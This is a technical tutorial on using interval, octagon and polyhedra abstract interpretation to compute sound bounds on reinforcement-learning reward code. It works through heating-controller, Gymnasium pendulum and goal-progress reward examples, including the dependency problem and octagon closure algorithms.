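# Bounding the output of numerical reward code with interval, octagon and polyhedra analysis

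## What it means to compute a bound on a reward program

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In simulated tasks, a short program called the reward code often computes the reward from the state, the action and sometimes the next state. Abstract interpretation analyses a program without running it on particular inputs. The analyser executes the code on descriptions of whole sets of values, such as "any temperature from 10 to 30", and produces a description that covers every value the code can return. For reward code, the useful description is a reward bound, an interval guaranteed to contain every reward the code can return for the allowed inputs.

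Reward code is short by the standards of program analysis. In *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025), five large language models (LLMs) wrote reward functions for a robot hand that rotates objects. The best function from each model was 24 to 43 lines long, compared with 111 for the human-written baseline.

### A three-line example

One example is a reward program that penalizes a heating controller for using power and rewards it for warmth. The program is invented, and its numbers are hand calculations, not published results.

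```
r = -0.5 * power
if temp >= 19: r = r + (temp - 19)
return r
```

The analysis needs assumptions about the inputs, the simplest being a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. If the temperature lies in [10, 30] and the power in [0, 4], the first line puts r in [−2, 0]. The test in the second line is a guard, a condition that an execution must satisfy to enter a branch. Inside the branch, the analyser can therefore assume that the temperature lies in [19, 30], so temp − 19 lies in [0, 11] and r in [−2, 11]. Executions that skip the branch leave r in [−2, 0]. Where the two paths meet, the analyser applies a join, which merges the two results into one description covering both, in this case [−2, 11].

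A transfer function is the rule for computing the description after one operation, such as subtracting 19, from the description before it. The whole analysis consists of transfer functions and joins, applied in the order of the code.

The result happens to be tight, since full power at 15 degrees gives exactly −2 and no power at 30 degrees gives exactly 11. It holds only for inputs inside the box. If the simulator produces 35 degrees with the heater off, the code returns 16, which doesn't contradict the analysis because 35 degrees is outside the box.

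### Why anyone wants the range

If temperature has no upper limit, the same steps give [−2, +∞). The upper bound is infinite because one term can grow without limit, so the controller receives more reward as the room gets hotter. A thousand test runs in a mild simulated climate might never show this.

The scale of a reward matters even when every term is finite. Eureka, the earlier system on which *Text2Touch* builds, added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the LLM had written. Field and colleagues observed that the scale of those rewards varies widely, so a fixed bonus can hamper learning. They let the LLM scale the bonus, and a penalty for early termination, inside the reward. Without that change, the solve rate was 0% for all five models. With it and a more explicit function signature, solve rates ranged from 10% to 84%. The experiment compares prompts, so it does not establish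 that computed bounds would have helped, but anyone choosing a bonus by hand would want to know the range of the reward it is added to.

Some researchers already derive such ranges by hand, using what amounts to interval analysis. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, uses two rewards at different stages and proves that both stay in [0, 1], so that two settings of the training algorithm need no re-tuning between stages. A penalty factor 1 − λr, with λ in [0, 1) and r in [0, 1], lies in (0, 1], and multiplying by such factors cannot raise a score above its starting value, which is at most 1. The same appendix notes that a model can still learn nothing from a bounded reward if every attempt at a prompt receives the same value.

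A limit on the reward per step also gives a limit on the discounted return, the quantity that many algorithms maximise. The return is G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, then

|G| ≤ R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ),

by the formula for a geometric series. Keeping the two ends apart is sharper: rewards in [a, b] give a return in [a/(1 − γ), b/(1 − γ)]. For the heating code with γ = 0.99 this is [−200, 1100]. If the episode lasts exactly 100 steps, the factor 1/(1 − γ) = 100 becomes (1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ), about 63.4, and the range shrinks to roughly [−127, 697].

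Errors scale in the same way, so with γ = 0.99, a reward bound that is one unit too high makes the return bound 100 units too high. A tight reward bound can still give a loose return bound, because the calculation allows a room to stay at 30 degrees forever with the heater off. Ruling that out requires analysing the dynamics as well as the reward. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) analyses the dynamics, but one of its theorems still assumes that every single-step reward lies between known limits r_min and r_max, which a reward bound supplies.

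A bound on a program's reward does not show whether the program rewards the right behaviour. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studies verifiers, programs that check a language model's answer and reward it if it passes, and shows that realistic bugs let wrong answers receive high reward. If a verifier returns only 0 or 1, the bound [0, 1] holds with or without such a bug. The paper's remedy is fuzzing, or running the verifier on many generated inputs before training starts. Fuzzing finds bad cases that a bound would never reveal, but it cannot prove that none remain.

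### Soundness, and why exact answers are out of reach

An analysis is sound if it never omits a value that the program can produce. For reward code f and a set of allowed inputs B, the interval [a, b] is sound when f(x) lies in [a, b] for every x in B. A transfer function is sound when its output description covers every result of applying the operation to values in its input description. Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, presents the theorem that composing sound transfer functions gives a sound analysis of the whole program. This makes the method practical because the designer proves each transfer function sound once, and the guarantee extends to every program built from those operations.

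Tools that search code for suspicious patterns give a weaker guarantee than a computed bound. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 such checks to control code written by an LLM, including three for outputs outside permitted ranges such as [0, 500] and two for unguarded divisions. These checks take little compute and catch real mistakes, but they do not follow values through the program, so passing them does not prove that the output stays in range.

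If an analyser has no rule for an operation, it can still be sound by returning top, the description that allows every value. For intervals, top is (−∞, +∞). Soundness alone is a poor measure of quality, because an analyser that returned top for every program would be sound but give no useful bounds.

No analyser can return the exact range of every reward program. Reward code could, for example, run some other program to its end and then return 1000. The value 1000 is in its range exactly when the other program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm decides halting for every program. Rice's theorem extends this to all non-trivial properties of what programs compute. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that a verification tool can respond by giving up full automation, generality, or completeness, which is the ability to confirm every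 true property. Abstract interpretation gives up completeness. Much reward code is simpler than the general programs these theorems cover. For code without loops that only adds, multiplies and compares real numbers, exact ranges over a box are computable in principle, though the computing time rises steeply with the number of variables.

A computed range can be wider than necessary and still be correct. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a shop bill. Four prices add up to €75.60, and rounding each one up gives €10, €40, €25 and €5, or €80 in all. The rounded total proves that €80 is enough to pay the bill, but it can't show that €78 is also enough. Program analysts call this kind of failure a false alarm, meaning that the program meets its requirement but the analysis fails to prove it. Similarly,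 a reward bound of [−2, 11] proves that the reward never exceeds 20, while a bound of [−50, 50] for the same code is also correct but too wide to show whether the reward can exceed 20.

Urban and Miné point out that some tools are sound only for an idealised version of the language, for instance one that computes with real numbers where the actual program uses floating point. The output of reward code running in floating point can then fall outside the computed bounds by a rounding error.

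### Three shapes in the plane

An abstract domain is a family of descriptions together with rules for computing on them. The interval domain keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable but no relations between variables, so with two variables its descriptions are rectangles. The octagon domain adds bounds on sums and differences of two variables, written ±x ± y ≤ c. These constraints cut the corners off the rectangle at 45 degrees, leaving a shape with at most eight sides. The polyhedra domain allows any linear inequalities, so with two variables its descriptions are convex polygons with edges at any angle.

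*The Octagon Abstract Domain* (Miné, 2006) shows one set of points enclosed in each of the three shapes. For a numerical example, suppose the program can reach four states, (0, 0), (4, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 2), and the reward is 2y − x. The true rewards are then 0, 0, 4 and 2. The table gives the smallest enclosing shape in each domain and the range of the reward over that shape, by direct calculation.

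| Domain | Constraints on x and y | Area | Range of 2y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ x ≤ 4, 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 | 12 | [−4, 6] |
| Octagons | the same, with x + y ≤ 6 and −1 ≤ x − y ≤ 2 | 7.5 | [−2, 4] |
| Polyhedra | x ≤ 2y, 2y ≤ 3x, x + 2y ≤ 8 | 4 | [0, 4] |

The rectangle's bound is −4 because it includes the corner (4, 0), which no execution reaches. The octagon cuts off that corner but keeps (2, 0), where the reward would be −2. The polygon gives the exact bound here, as it always does for a finite set of points and a linear reward, because a linear function takes its extreme values at corners and every corner of the smallest polygon is one of the points. A curved set may have no smallest enclosing polygon. For example, a speed limit such as x² + y² ≤ 1 describes a disc, and adding another edge can always make a polygon fit the disc more closely. The richer shapes also take more computation,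 polyhedra far more than octagons.

### Where the looseness comes from

A bound can be loose because the domain is limited, as the table shows, or because a transfer function is crude. In the heating code, an analyser that ignored the guard would let temp − 19 range over [−9, 11] inside the branch and would return [−11, 11] instead of [−2, 11]. Both bounds are sound, and the interval domain can express either one. The best transfer function for an operation returns the smallest description in the domain that covers all the results, when a smallest one exists. Designers sometimes use a less precise one because the best can be hard to derive or slow to run.

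An analysis can give loose bounds even when it uses the best transfer function at every step. Miné gives a two-step example on whole numbers, which doubles 0 and 1 and then keeps only results that are at most 1. Doubling gives 0 and 2, and only 0 passes the filter, so the best interval for the two steps together is [0, 0]. Applying the best interval transfer function at each step instead gives [0, 2] after doubling, which includes a 1 that never occurs, and [0, 1] after the filter.

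In code over continuous state, the same loss usually comes from using one variable twice. Let a = temp − 19 and b = temp − 20, with the temperature in [10, 30] as before, and let the reward be a − b, which always equals 1. Interval analysis gives the exact ranges [−9, 11] for a and [−10, 10] for b, but it gives [−19, 21] for the difference because the intervals don't record that a and b come from the same temperature.

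One fix is to treat several lines as a single operation. Monniaux, in *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints*, gives a method for generating a transfer function for a block of linear assignments and tests. For the block above, the best interval rule would return [1, 1]. Miné warns that the number of possible blocks grows combinatorially with their size, so nobody can prepare rules for all of them in advance. The other fix is to use a domain that can carry the relation a − b = 1 from one line to the next, as both octagons and polyhedra can.

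### Origins, and a gap in the literature

Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, recalls that Radhia Cousot attended a summer school in 1973 where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants, facts that hold whenever execution reaches a given point. She had the idea of calculating invariants, starting with intervals. The calculation ran forever on loops, so she and Patrick Cousot introduced widening, which pushes unstable bounds to infinity. They published a conference paper in 1976 and the general theory a year later in *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977). Cousot and Halbwachs (1978) introduced polyhedra in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*. Miné introduced octagons in 2001 in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, the conference paper that the 2006 article extends. Industry has used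 the approach on programs much larger than any reward function. Urban and Miné report that the analyser Astrée handles avionics code of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

No published study appears to apply octagon or polyhedra analysis to a collection of reward functions. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares rectangles, octagons and more general polyhedra, but as descriptions of the states an agent can reach. pyRDDLGym, a toolkit for planning problems, computes bounds on the reward of a planning model, but only with intervals. How much octagons or polyhedra would tighten the bounds on typical reward code therefore has to be worked out program by program, with results from other numerical software as a guide.

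## The pendulum reward: where intervals are exact and where they fail

Gymnasium, the successor to an older library called Gym, is a Python collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. In one of its standard tasks, the agent applies torque to a pendulum, trying to swing it upright and hold it there. The documentation, Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, defines the reward as

r = −(θ² + 0.1·speed² + 0.001·torque²),

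where θ is the angle from upright in radians, normalised to lie between −π and π. The same documentation gives a minimum reward of −16.2736044 and a maximum of zero. Interval analysis can compute this range from the source code, but it needs suitable rules for two operations and a limit that the reward line does not contain. Except for those two documented values and results credited to a named work, the ranges below are hand calculations.

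### The code and the rules

The University of Leoben hosts a near-verbatim copy of Gym's source file for the pendulum. With shorter names and the default constants filled in, one simulation step amounts to this:

```
u = clip(u, -2, 2)
angle = (th + pi) % (2*pi) - pi
r = -(angle**2 + 0.1*speed**2 + 0.001*u**2)
speed = clip(speed + 0.05*(15*sin(th) + 3*u), -8, 8)
th = th + 0.05*speed
```

Here u is the torque, and th is the raw angle, which keeps growing if the pendulum keeps going round. The operator % takes the remainder after division. The first three lines are the reward code, and the last two are the dynamics, which produce the next state. The Leoben copy also doubles the action before clipping it, but this doesn't change the reward bound, because the clip puts the torque in [−2, 2] whatever the action was.

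The transfer functions come from interval arithmetic. *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (2007) credits the basic rules of interval arithmetic to Warmus, Sunaga and Moore. The table adds rules for modulo and clipping.

| Operation | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] |
| [a, b] − [c, d] | [a − d, b − c] |
| [a, b] · [c, d] | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
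| [a, b]² | [0, max(a², b²)] if the interval contains 0; otherwise from the smaller to the larger of a² and b² |
| [a, b] % m, with m > 0 | [a − km, b − km] if some whole number k has km ≤ a and b < (k + 1)m; otherwise [0, m] |
| clip([a, b], l, h) | [clip(a, l, h), clip(b, l, h)] |

Multiplication needs all four endpoint products because a negative factor reverses the order. Squaring needs the check for zero because x² has its minimum there, and zero may lie inside the interval. Clipping needs only the endpoints, since a larger input never gives a smaller output. The remainder rises steadily from 0 towards m and then drops back to 0, so the result for an interval that crosses a drop is the whole range [0, m].

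Suppose the raw angle and the action can be any numbers, and the speed lies in [−8, 8]. The clip puts u in [−2, 2]. The angle remains unbounded after adding π, the modulo rule gives [0, 2π], and subtracting π gives [−π, π]. The squares of the angle, speed and u lie in [0, 9.8696], [0, 64] and [0, 4]. Multiplying by the weights turns the last two into [0, 6.4] and [0, 0.004], so the sum lies in [0, 16.2736]. Negating it gives [−16.2736, 0], the documented range.

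The simulator can also reach the upper end of the interval and come very close to the lower end. A pendulum at rest upright, with no torque, earns exactly zero. Suppose instead that it starts upright with speed 1, the fastest start the default settings allow, and the full torque of 2 acts in the direction of motion. After 13 steps of the code above, the pendulum is at 3.13 radians, almost straight down, with speed 8. The next reward is −16.22, and starting slightly past upright brings the reward even closer to the minimum.

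### Writing the square as a product

Many programmers would write `angle*angle` instead of `angle**2`. An analyser that applies the multiplication rule to two copies of [−π, π] gets [−9.8696, 9.8696], because the rule allows one factor to be −π while the other is π. With all three squares written as products, the analyser bounds both the cost and the reward by [−16.2736, 16.2736]. The reward bound is sound, but its upper end is too high by the full width of the true range.

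This is the dependency problem. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, which also caused the loose bound on a − b in the heating example. *Worst-case analysis of array beampatterns using interval arithmetic* (2023) gives the simplest case, in which multiplying [−1, 1] by itself gives [−1, 1], although the squares of the numbers in that interval range only from 0 to 1.

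Multiplying a variable by itself loses precision only when its interval contains both negative and positive numbers. If x lies in [2, 3], the multiplication rule gives [4, 9], which is exact. If x lies in [a, b] with a < 0 < b, the upper end is still exact, but the lower end is ab instead of 0. In the pendulum reward, this error raises the upper bound by 9.8696 for the angle, 6.4 for the speed and only 0.004 for the torque. Rewriting the angle term alone would lower the upper bound from 16.2736 to 6.404.

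The loose upper bound would matter in a task where the agent can end an episode early. If every reward is zero or less, staying longer can never increase the agent's total, but this can't be proved from an upper bound of 16.27.

Van Emden and Moa write in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis* that "expressions are not functions". The products and the squares compute the same function of the state, but interval arithmetic works on the expression and can return a different range for each way of writing it. Van Emden and Moa add that the computed interval is typically considerably wider than the true range, but that the gap shrinks as the input intervals narrow.

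*Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007), which describes a library for interval arithmetic, suggests two remedies: replacing the expression with an equivalent one, or dividing the input interval into smaller pieces. For the pendulum, an analyser could look for a variable multiplied by itself and apply the squaring rule. This check takes little compute, but a purely textual version would miss a product of two variables that hold copies of the same angle.

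### When one occurrence is enough

A classical theorem identifies expressions that avoid this loss. If a function is continuous over a box and each variable occurs at most once in its expression, interval evaluation in exact real arithmetic returns the true range. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) states the theorem in this form, which is credited to Moore's 1966 work.

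This is because two parts of such an expression never share a variable, so any value of one part can occur with any value of the other, as the interval rules assume. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase of the interval discrete Fourier* (2022) uses this argument in its proof, where the possible combinations form a box because no variable is repeated. Continuity ensures that the values fill an interval without gaps.

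The pendulum's third line meets these conditions when its inputs are the normalised angle, the speed and the torque. Each input occurs once, and squaring, scaling and adding are continuous. The theorem therefore guarantees that interval analysis gives the exact range, [−16.2736, 0]. If the squares are written as products, each variable occurs twice and the guarantee no longer applies.

Expanding a formula can have the same effect. For example, the reward −(v − 1)² encourages a speed v near 1, with v in [0, 3]. Here v occurs once, so v − 1 lies in [−1, 2], its square in [0, 4] and the reward in [−4, 0], which is the exact range. The expanded form is −v² + 2v − 1, where v occurs twice, and interval arithmetic adds [−9, 0], [0, 6] and −1 to get [−10, 5]. Polynomials in their usual form repeat variables like this, and *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase of the interval discrete Fourier*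 notes that a rearrangement without repeats is generally hard to find.

Some functions have no such rearrangement. *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* gives the example x·eˣ, which can't be written with a single x. For some of these functions, an analyser can use monotonicity instead. If a continuous function only rises or only falls as each input increases, its extreme values lie at corners of the input box, so evaluating the corners gives the exact range. On [−0.5, 1], x·eˣ only rises, and its endpoints give [−0.30, 2.72], while plain interval multiplication gives [−1.36, 2.72]. This method does not work directly on the pendulum's angle term, which falls as the angle goes from −π to 0 and rises from 0 to π.

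### What the modulo rule contributes

A sound analyser with no rule for % returns top for the remainder. The angle is then unbounded, its square lies in [0, +∞), and the reward bound becomes (−∞, 0]. The upper bound stays at 0 because the squaring rule never returns a negative number. If the code also writes its squares as products, the analyser loses the upper bound too and returns (−∞, +∞).

Removing the modulo from the program moves the reward's lower bound to about −6,853, more than 400 times as far from zero as before. The raw angle changes by at most 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 radians per step, and an episode ends after 200 steps. By the last reward the angle has changed 199 times, so it lies within π + 79.6, or about 82.7 radians, of zero. The reward subtracts the square of this angle, which accounts for nearly all of the new bound.

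The analyser's remainder rule must also match the programming language. When the divisor is positive, Python's remainder is never negative. The C function fmod gives its result the sign of the number being divided, so the remainder can lie between −2π and 2π and the "normalised" angle between −3π and π. A direct translation of the pendulum code into C could therefore return rewards close to −95.23. An analyser that used Python's rule on the translation would still return [−16.2736, 0], which is unsound.

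Even the correct rule can give a loose result, because the remainder is not continuous. Suppose the pendulum is motionless and almost straight down, with th in [3, 3.3] and no torque. Then th + π lies in [6.14, 6.44], which contains 2π, about 6.28. The true normalised angles therefore form two separate pieces, [3, π] and [−π, −2.98]. A single interval containing both pieces must also contain the gap between them, so the analysis returns [−π, π] for the angle and [−9.87, 0] for the reward. The true reward range is [−9.87, −8.90]. The computed range includes 0, the reward for standing upright, which none of these states can produce.

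The variable th occurs only once in the expression, so the failure comes from the jump alone. A single transfer function for the remainder, subtraction and square would avoid it, because together these operations compute the squared distance from th to the nearest upright position, which changes continuously as the pendulum passes through the bottom. When th can be any number, the jump causes no loss of precision, because the normalised angle takes every value from −π up to π.

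### A speed limit from outside the reward line

The bound of [−8, 8] on the speed was an assumption that the first three lines of the code don't support. An analyser given only the reward code must allow any speed, so it returns (−∞, 0] for the reward. The clip in the fourth line limits the speed, but it runs after the program computes the reward, so it affects only the rewards of later steps.

To use that clip, the analysis must also cover the simulation loop. The default initial speed lies in [−1, 1], and every later speed has passed through the clip, so the speed lies in [−8, 8] whenever the reward line runs. An analyser can find this range without help. Miné describes how interval analysis of a loop adds the new values from each pass to those already found. In one step, gravity and torque change the speed by at most 0.05 × (15 + 6) = 1.05, so the interval grows from [−1, 1] to [−2.05,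 2.05], then to [−3.1, 3.1], and so on, until the seventh update reaches the clip and the interval stops at [−8, 8].

Without the clip, the velocity interval would keep growing. After 199 updates it would be [−209.95, 209.95], and the lower bound on the last reward of an episode would be about −4,418. With no limit on the number of steps, the reward bound would be (−∞, 0]. The −4,418 bound is far too pessimistic because it is computed as if gravity sped the pendulum up at every step, whereas gravity slows it down on the way back up. Intervals cannot represent this relation between angle and speed.

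The argument also depends on how the episode starts. According to a comment in the Leoben copy, custom reset limits can put the state out of bounds. If a user allows initial speeds of up to 20, the first reward can be as low as −(9.8696 + 40 + 0.004), or about −49.87, because it is computed before the clip first runs. A custom initial angle cannot cause this problem, because the modulo normalises it before the reward line uses it.

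In another version of the task, from Google (2020), the dynamics function clips the torque, so anyone analysing a reward function separately from those dynamics would also have to supply the torque limit.

### Ranges that programmers declare by hand

Every Gym environment (a simulated task) had an attribute called `reward_range`, which Gym's documentation describes as the minimum and maximum possible rewards. The default was (−∞, +∞), and programmers could set a narrower range by hand. The Leoben copy of the pendulum keeps the default, even though a comment at the top of its file gives the exact minimum and maximum.

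No analysis supported these declarations. Gym's documentation shows a wrapper, a layer of code around an environment, that clips rewards to two limits and records those limits as its `reward_range` in a separate statement. If a programmer changed one statement and forgot the other, the declared range would be wrong. Gymnasium inherited the attribute, and in its source code a wrapper that declares no range returns the range of the environment inside it. A wrapper that multiplied every reward by 10 would therefore report the old range unless the programmer declared a new one.

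The attribute's meaning was not stable either. Gymnasium's later *Env* documentation describes it as the minimum and maximum possible rewards "for an agent over an episode", which a reader could take to mean the total. If every step of the pendulum task could earn the minimum, a range for the total over 200 steps would have to extend to about −3,255.

Gymnasium's developers deprecated the `reward_range` attribute in version 0.29.0, released on 14 July 2023, and announced that version 1.0 would remove it. Version 1.0.0 followed on 8 October 2024 (Gymnasium, 2026). Its release notes describe several removals but do not mention `reward_range`, so the notes alone do not confirm its removal.

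TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library built on PyTorch, still has a field for describing the reward. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.custom.pendulum* uses the same formula as Gym and declares the reward unbounded. The torque and speed limits are parameters, so an analyser would need their values. With limits T and S, the rules above give a reward bound of [−(π² + 0.1·S² + 0.001·T²), 0], provided the initial speed is also within S.

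The same file declares that the raw angle lies in [−π, π], which is false after some steps. From an angle of π and a new speed of 8, the program stores 3.54 as the next angle without normalising it. The reward bound still holds because the reward line applies the modulo to any angle it receives. But an analyser that used the declared limits to bound the next angle would start from a false assumption.

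## A reward for progress toward a goal: what octagons add

In navigation tasks, programmers often reward an agent for getting closer to its goal. The reward code receives the distance to the goal before a step, d, and the distance after it, d′, and returns d − d′. Suppose that both distances lie in [0, 10] and that one step changes the distance by at most 0.1. The reward then ranges over [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval analysis returns [−10, 10], which is 100 times as wide, but octagon analysis can return the exact range. These numbers, and all others below without a named source, are hand calculations.

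Rewriting the formula helped with the pendulum but does not help here, because each variable occurs only once in d − d′ and interval arithmetic already gives the exact range over the box. The bound is loose because the box contains states such as d = 10 and d′ = 0, which violate the 0.1 limit but which separate bounds on d and d′ cannot exclude. Splitting the box into smaller ones tightens the bound but is inefficient. If an analyser divides each distance into 100 pieces of length 0.1 and discards the combinations that violate the limit, it keeps 494 small boxes and still returns only [−0.3, 0.3]. An octagon expresses the limit with two constraints, d − d′ ≤ 0.1 and d′ − d ≤ 0.1.

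Like the pendulum's speed limit, the 0.1 is an assumption from outside the reward line. A robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second moves at most 0.1 metres in a time step of 0.05 seconds, so its distance from a fixed goal changes by at most 0.1 metres. If the simulator picks a new goal between the two measurements, the distance can change by more than that, and the reward bound no longer applies.

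### Storing an octagon in a matrix

Octagons build on a simpler data structure from timed-systems verification, the difference-bound matrix. Each entry in the matrix stores one constraint of the form v − u ≤ c. To fit sums into this form, Miné uses two symbols for every program variable, one for the variable and one for its negation. The constraint d + d′ ≤ 20 then becomes d − (−d′) ≤ 20, and d ≤ 10 becomes d − (−d) ≤ 20.

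In the finished matrix for the progress reward, shown below, the entry in row u and column v is an upper bound on v − u.

| | d | −d | d′ | −d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **−d** | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.1 |
| **d′** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **−d′** | 20 | 0.1 | 20 | 0 |

The entry in row d′, column d holds the upper bound on the reward, d − d′ ≤ 0.1. The entry in row −d, column −d′ holds the same constraint, because −d′ − (−d) is also d − d′. Miné calls a matrix coherent when all such pairs agree. With n variables, the matrix has 4n² entries, which describe 2n² different constraints. Two variables therefore give eight constraints, one for each side of the octagon.

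Some entries in the table do not come from the input assumptions. Nobody stated that d + d′ ≤ 20, for example. The analyser derives such constraints by a procedure called closure, which treats the matrix as a map of distances between the symbols. If w − u ≤ a and v − w ≤ b, then adding the two inequalities gives v − u ≤ a + b, just as a road from u to w and another from w to v make a route from u to v. The tightest bound obtainable by such additions is the length of the shortest route. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds all shortest routes by taking each symbol w in turn and checking every pair u, v for a shorter route through w:

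m(u, v) ← min( m(u, v), m(u, w) + m(w, v) ).

Suppose the reward code has a branch for robots near the goal, which it enters when d′ ≤ 0.5. The guard lowers the entry in row −d′, column d′ from 20 to 1. The route from −d through −d′ and d′ to d now has length 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so 2d ≤ 1.2 and d ≤ 0.6. Interval analysis would leave the upper limit of d at 10 despite this guard, so any term in the branch that depends on d would get a far wider range than necessary.

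Shortest routes alone are not quite enough, because they treat d and −d as unrelated symbols. The shortest route from −d to d′ goes through d and has length 20.1, even though d ≤ 10 and d′ ≤ 10 obviously imply d + d′ ≤ 20. Miné therefore adds a second rule, which combines the separate bounds on two variables:

m(u, v) ← min( m(u, v), (m(u, −u) + m(−v, v))/2 ).

For u = −d and v = d′ this gives (20 + 20)/2 = 20. A matrix with a zero diagonal that neither rule can improve is strongly closed. Over the real numbers, every finite bound in such a matrix is the tightest possible, since some point of the octagon reaches it. The analyser can then find a variable's interval by halving two entries. It can also compute a join by taking the larger of the two bounds in each position, which gives the smallest octagon covering both branches. If the matrices are not closed first, the join is still sound but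 can be larger than necessary.

Closure also detects contradictions. A safety check in the reward code might subtract 100 whenever the distance jumps from at most 1 to at least 2. These conditions and the 0.1 limit create a round trip from −d through d, d′ and −d′ back to −d, with length 2 + 0.1 − 4 + 0.1 = −1.8. A negative round trip means that some quantity would have to be less than itself, so no state satisfies all the constraints, and the analyser can discard the branch and its penalty. Interval analysis would include the penalty in the reward bound because it tracks only the separate ranges, d in [0, 1] and d′ in [2, 10], which don't contradict each other.

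### What octagons cost

Memory grows with the square of the number of variables, and the time for a full closure grows with the cube. For 20 variables, the matrix has 1,600 entries and Floyd–Warshall makes 64,000 comparisons, which is a trivial amount of work. For 1,000 variables, the matrix has 4 million entries and Floyd–Warshall makes 8 billion comparisons, and an analyser may need to restore closure many times in one program. Miné's incremental version takes only quadratic time when the constraints on a single variable change. For large programs, Miné relates only selected groups of variables to one another, so in practice time and memory grow linearly with program size. Few reward functions are long enough to need this, although an analysis that also covers the simulator might.

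Miné's algorithm for strong closure is more complicated than the two rules themselves, because applying either rule can undo the effect of the other. In *Octagons Revisited*, Schwarz and Seidl give a simpler cubic-time algorithm that works directly on pairs of program variables, without the extra symbols for negations. It also takes cubic time on integers, where Miné's exact method needs time proportional to n⁴.

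APRON, a library with a common interface to several numerical domains, lets users switch closure off. Operations then take quadratic time at worst, but are no longer guaranteed to be precise. The library can also store the matrix in ordinary floating-point numbers. It rounds every result upwards, which is safe because every entry is an upper bound. This rounding accounts for rounding errors in the analyser but not in the reward code.

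### Assigning the difference to a variable

The closed matrix contains the exact range of d − d′, so an analyser could read it from two entries. Most analysers instead analyse an assignment in the program, such as `r = d - d_next`, and then report the bounds on r. Analysing the assignment can lose nearly all the precision gained by using the octagon.

The equation r = d − d′ involves three variables, and an octagon constraint can involve only two. The octagon domain can represent r = d + 3 or r = −d exactly, but after `r = d - d_next` it can keep only bounds on r alone and on sums and differences such as r − d and r + d′. Sound transfer functions can differ in the bounds they compute.

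The crudest rule converts the octagon to intervals, evaluates the right-hand side and stores the result as the range of r. Miné's 2001 conference paper suggests this rule for general assignments. For the progress reward it returns [−10, 10], the same range that interval analysis gives without an octagon.

In the 2006 article, Miné adds a rule that also bounds r − d, r + d′ and the other combinations, simplifying each expression before evaluating it with intervals. Since r − d simplifies to −d′, it lies in [−10, 0], and r + d′ simplifies to d, which lies in [0, 10]. Closure then adds three inequalities:

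(r − d) + (r + d′) + (d − d′) ≤ 0 + 10 + 0.1.

The left side equals 2r, so r ≤ 5.05. The lower bound is −5.05 by the same argument. The resulting range is about half as wide as the interval bound but still 50 times as wide as the true range. This rule computes the bounds on r itself from intervals alone and uses the relation between d and d′ only indirectly, through closure.

The best rule finds the largest and smallest values of d − d′ over the whole octagon, and does the same for r − d, r + d′ and the other expressions that the octagon bounds. Finding each value means solving a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The result for r is [−0.1, 0.1].

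Miné obtained the best rule by converting the octagon to a polyhedron and back, which can take exponential time, and decided against using it in real analyses. Schwarz and Seidl show that linear programming can find the best octagon for a linear assignment in polynomial time over the rational numbers. If the octagon is already closed and the right-hand side contains a fixed number of variables, the time grows linearly with the number of variables in the program. They also prove that most constraints are irrelevant to a given objective. To maximise d − d′, a solver needs only constraints in which d appears with a plus sign and d′ with a minus sign. Exact optimisation over the integers is NP-hard, but an analyser can solve the rational version and round the result down.

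### Discounted progress

Potential-based shaping is a common variant of the progress reward. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a step from s to s′, the code then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 0.99, the added term is

r = d − 0.99·d′.

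The discount makes the intermediate distances cancel when the rewards are summed over an episode. After T steps, the discounted total is d₀ − γᵀ·d_T, where d₀ is the initial distance and d_T is the final one, so the route doesn't affect the total.

Interval analysis gives [−9.9, 10] for a single step. For the true range, it helps to split the expression:

r = 0.99·(d − d′) + 0.01·d.

The first term lies in [−0.099, 0.099] and the second in [0, 0.1], so r lies in [−0.099, 0.199]. Both bounds are attained, since a robot that moves from distance 10 to 9.9 earns 0.199, and one that moves from the goal to distance 0.1 earns −0.099. A linear program proves the upper bound using the same split, by adding 0.99 times the constraint d − d′ ≤ 0.1 to 0.01 times the constraint d ≤ 10.

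The table shows how much the assignment rule matters for both rewards.

| Method | d − d′ | d − 0.99·d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, or octagons with the interval rule | [−10, 10] | [−9.9, 10] |
| Octagons with simplification, then closure | [−5.05, 5.05] | [−5, 5.1] |
| Octagons with a linear program | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.099, 0.199] |

An analyst can't tell which of these rows to expect just from knowing that a tool "uses octagons". The tool's documentation would also have to describe how it handles assignments with more than two variables.

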